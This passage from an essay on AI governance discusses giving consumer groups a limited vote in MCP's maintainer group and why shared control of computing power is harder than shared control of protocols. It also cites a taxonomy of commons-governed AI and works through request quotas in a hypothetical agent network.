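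A vote limited to certain subjects would fit here, as it did for record rules in the hypothetical network. Consumer Reports and similar associates could elect two or three members to MCP's Core Maintainer group, with votes only on proposals about identity, consent and personal data. Engineers would still write the text and test it. The maintainers would decide which proposals fell under those headings and could use that power to keep the new members out of most decisions, so the new members would need a right of appeal to someone else.

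### Computing power

The protocols could be opened to more voters fairly easily, because an extra voter leaves no one with less to use. It is harder to share control of resources that run out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) offers a taxonomy that helps to show why. It covers arrangements in which communities collectively manage a resource they produce or depend on, and sorts them by five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and by Ostrom's eight principles, which gives 40 combinations.

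In Garrido-Merchán's view, the third principle most sharply separates a commons from a company, where owners make the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules come from statutes. A model can therefore look open without being a commons. If its developer licenses it openly but alone decides on the next version, people can use it but have no part in making the rules. Garrido-Merchán adds that technical design can govern a resource as effectively as written rules, for instance when a company decides who may use a model through its interface and who may download it.

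He names the shortage of computing power as one of the main obstacles to governing AI as a commons, because only a handful of companies and states have the largest clusters of chips. Public programmes in the United States and Europe pool computing power and offer it widely, but receiving hours on a public supercomputer does not give a researcher a vote on how the programme allocates them.

Collective choice is likely to be most contested over computing power. One user's share leaves less for others, which is not true of a protocol, and dissatisfied users can't copy a data centre as they can a specification. Data centre owners have also spent a great deal of money, so they have more to lose than the maintainers of a standard if users outvote them.

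The hypothetical network has this problem too. The six operators have argued over how to divide 100,000 requests an hour, but the host sets that total. If the host cut it to 80,000 to serve another customer, operator A's allowance under an equal share for each agent would fall from 60,000 requests to 48,000, and F's from 2,000 to 1,600. Changing the quota rule could not restore the 20,000 requests the operators had lost in total. They could ask for a contract that guarantees a minimum capacity and lets the host lower it only if four of the six agree. The host would probably charge for that guarantee, and A would have the strongest reason to pay because it has the most to lose.
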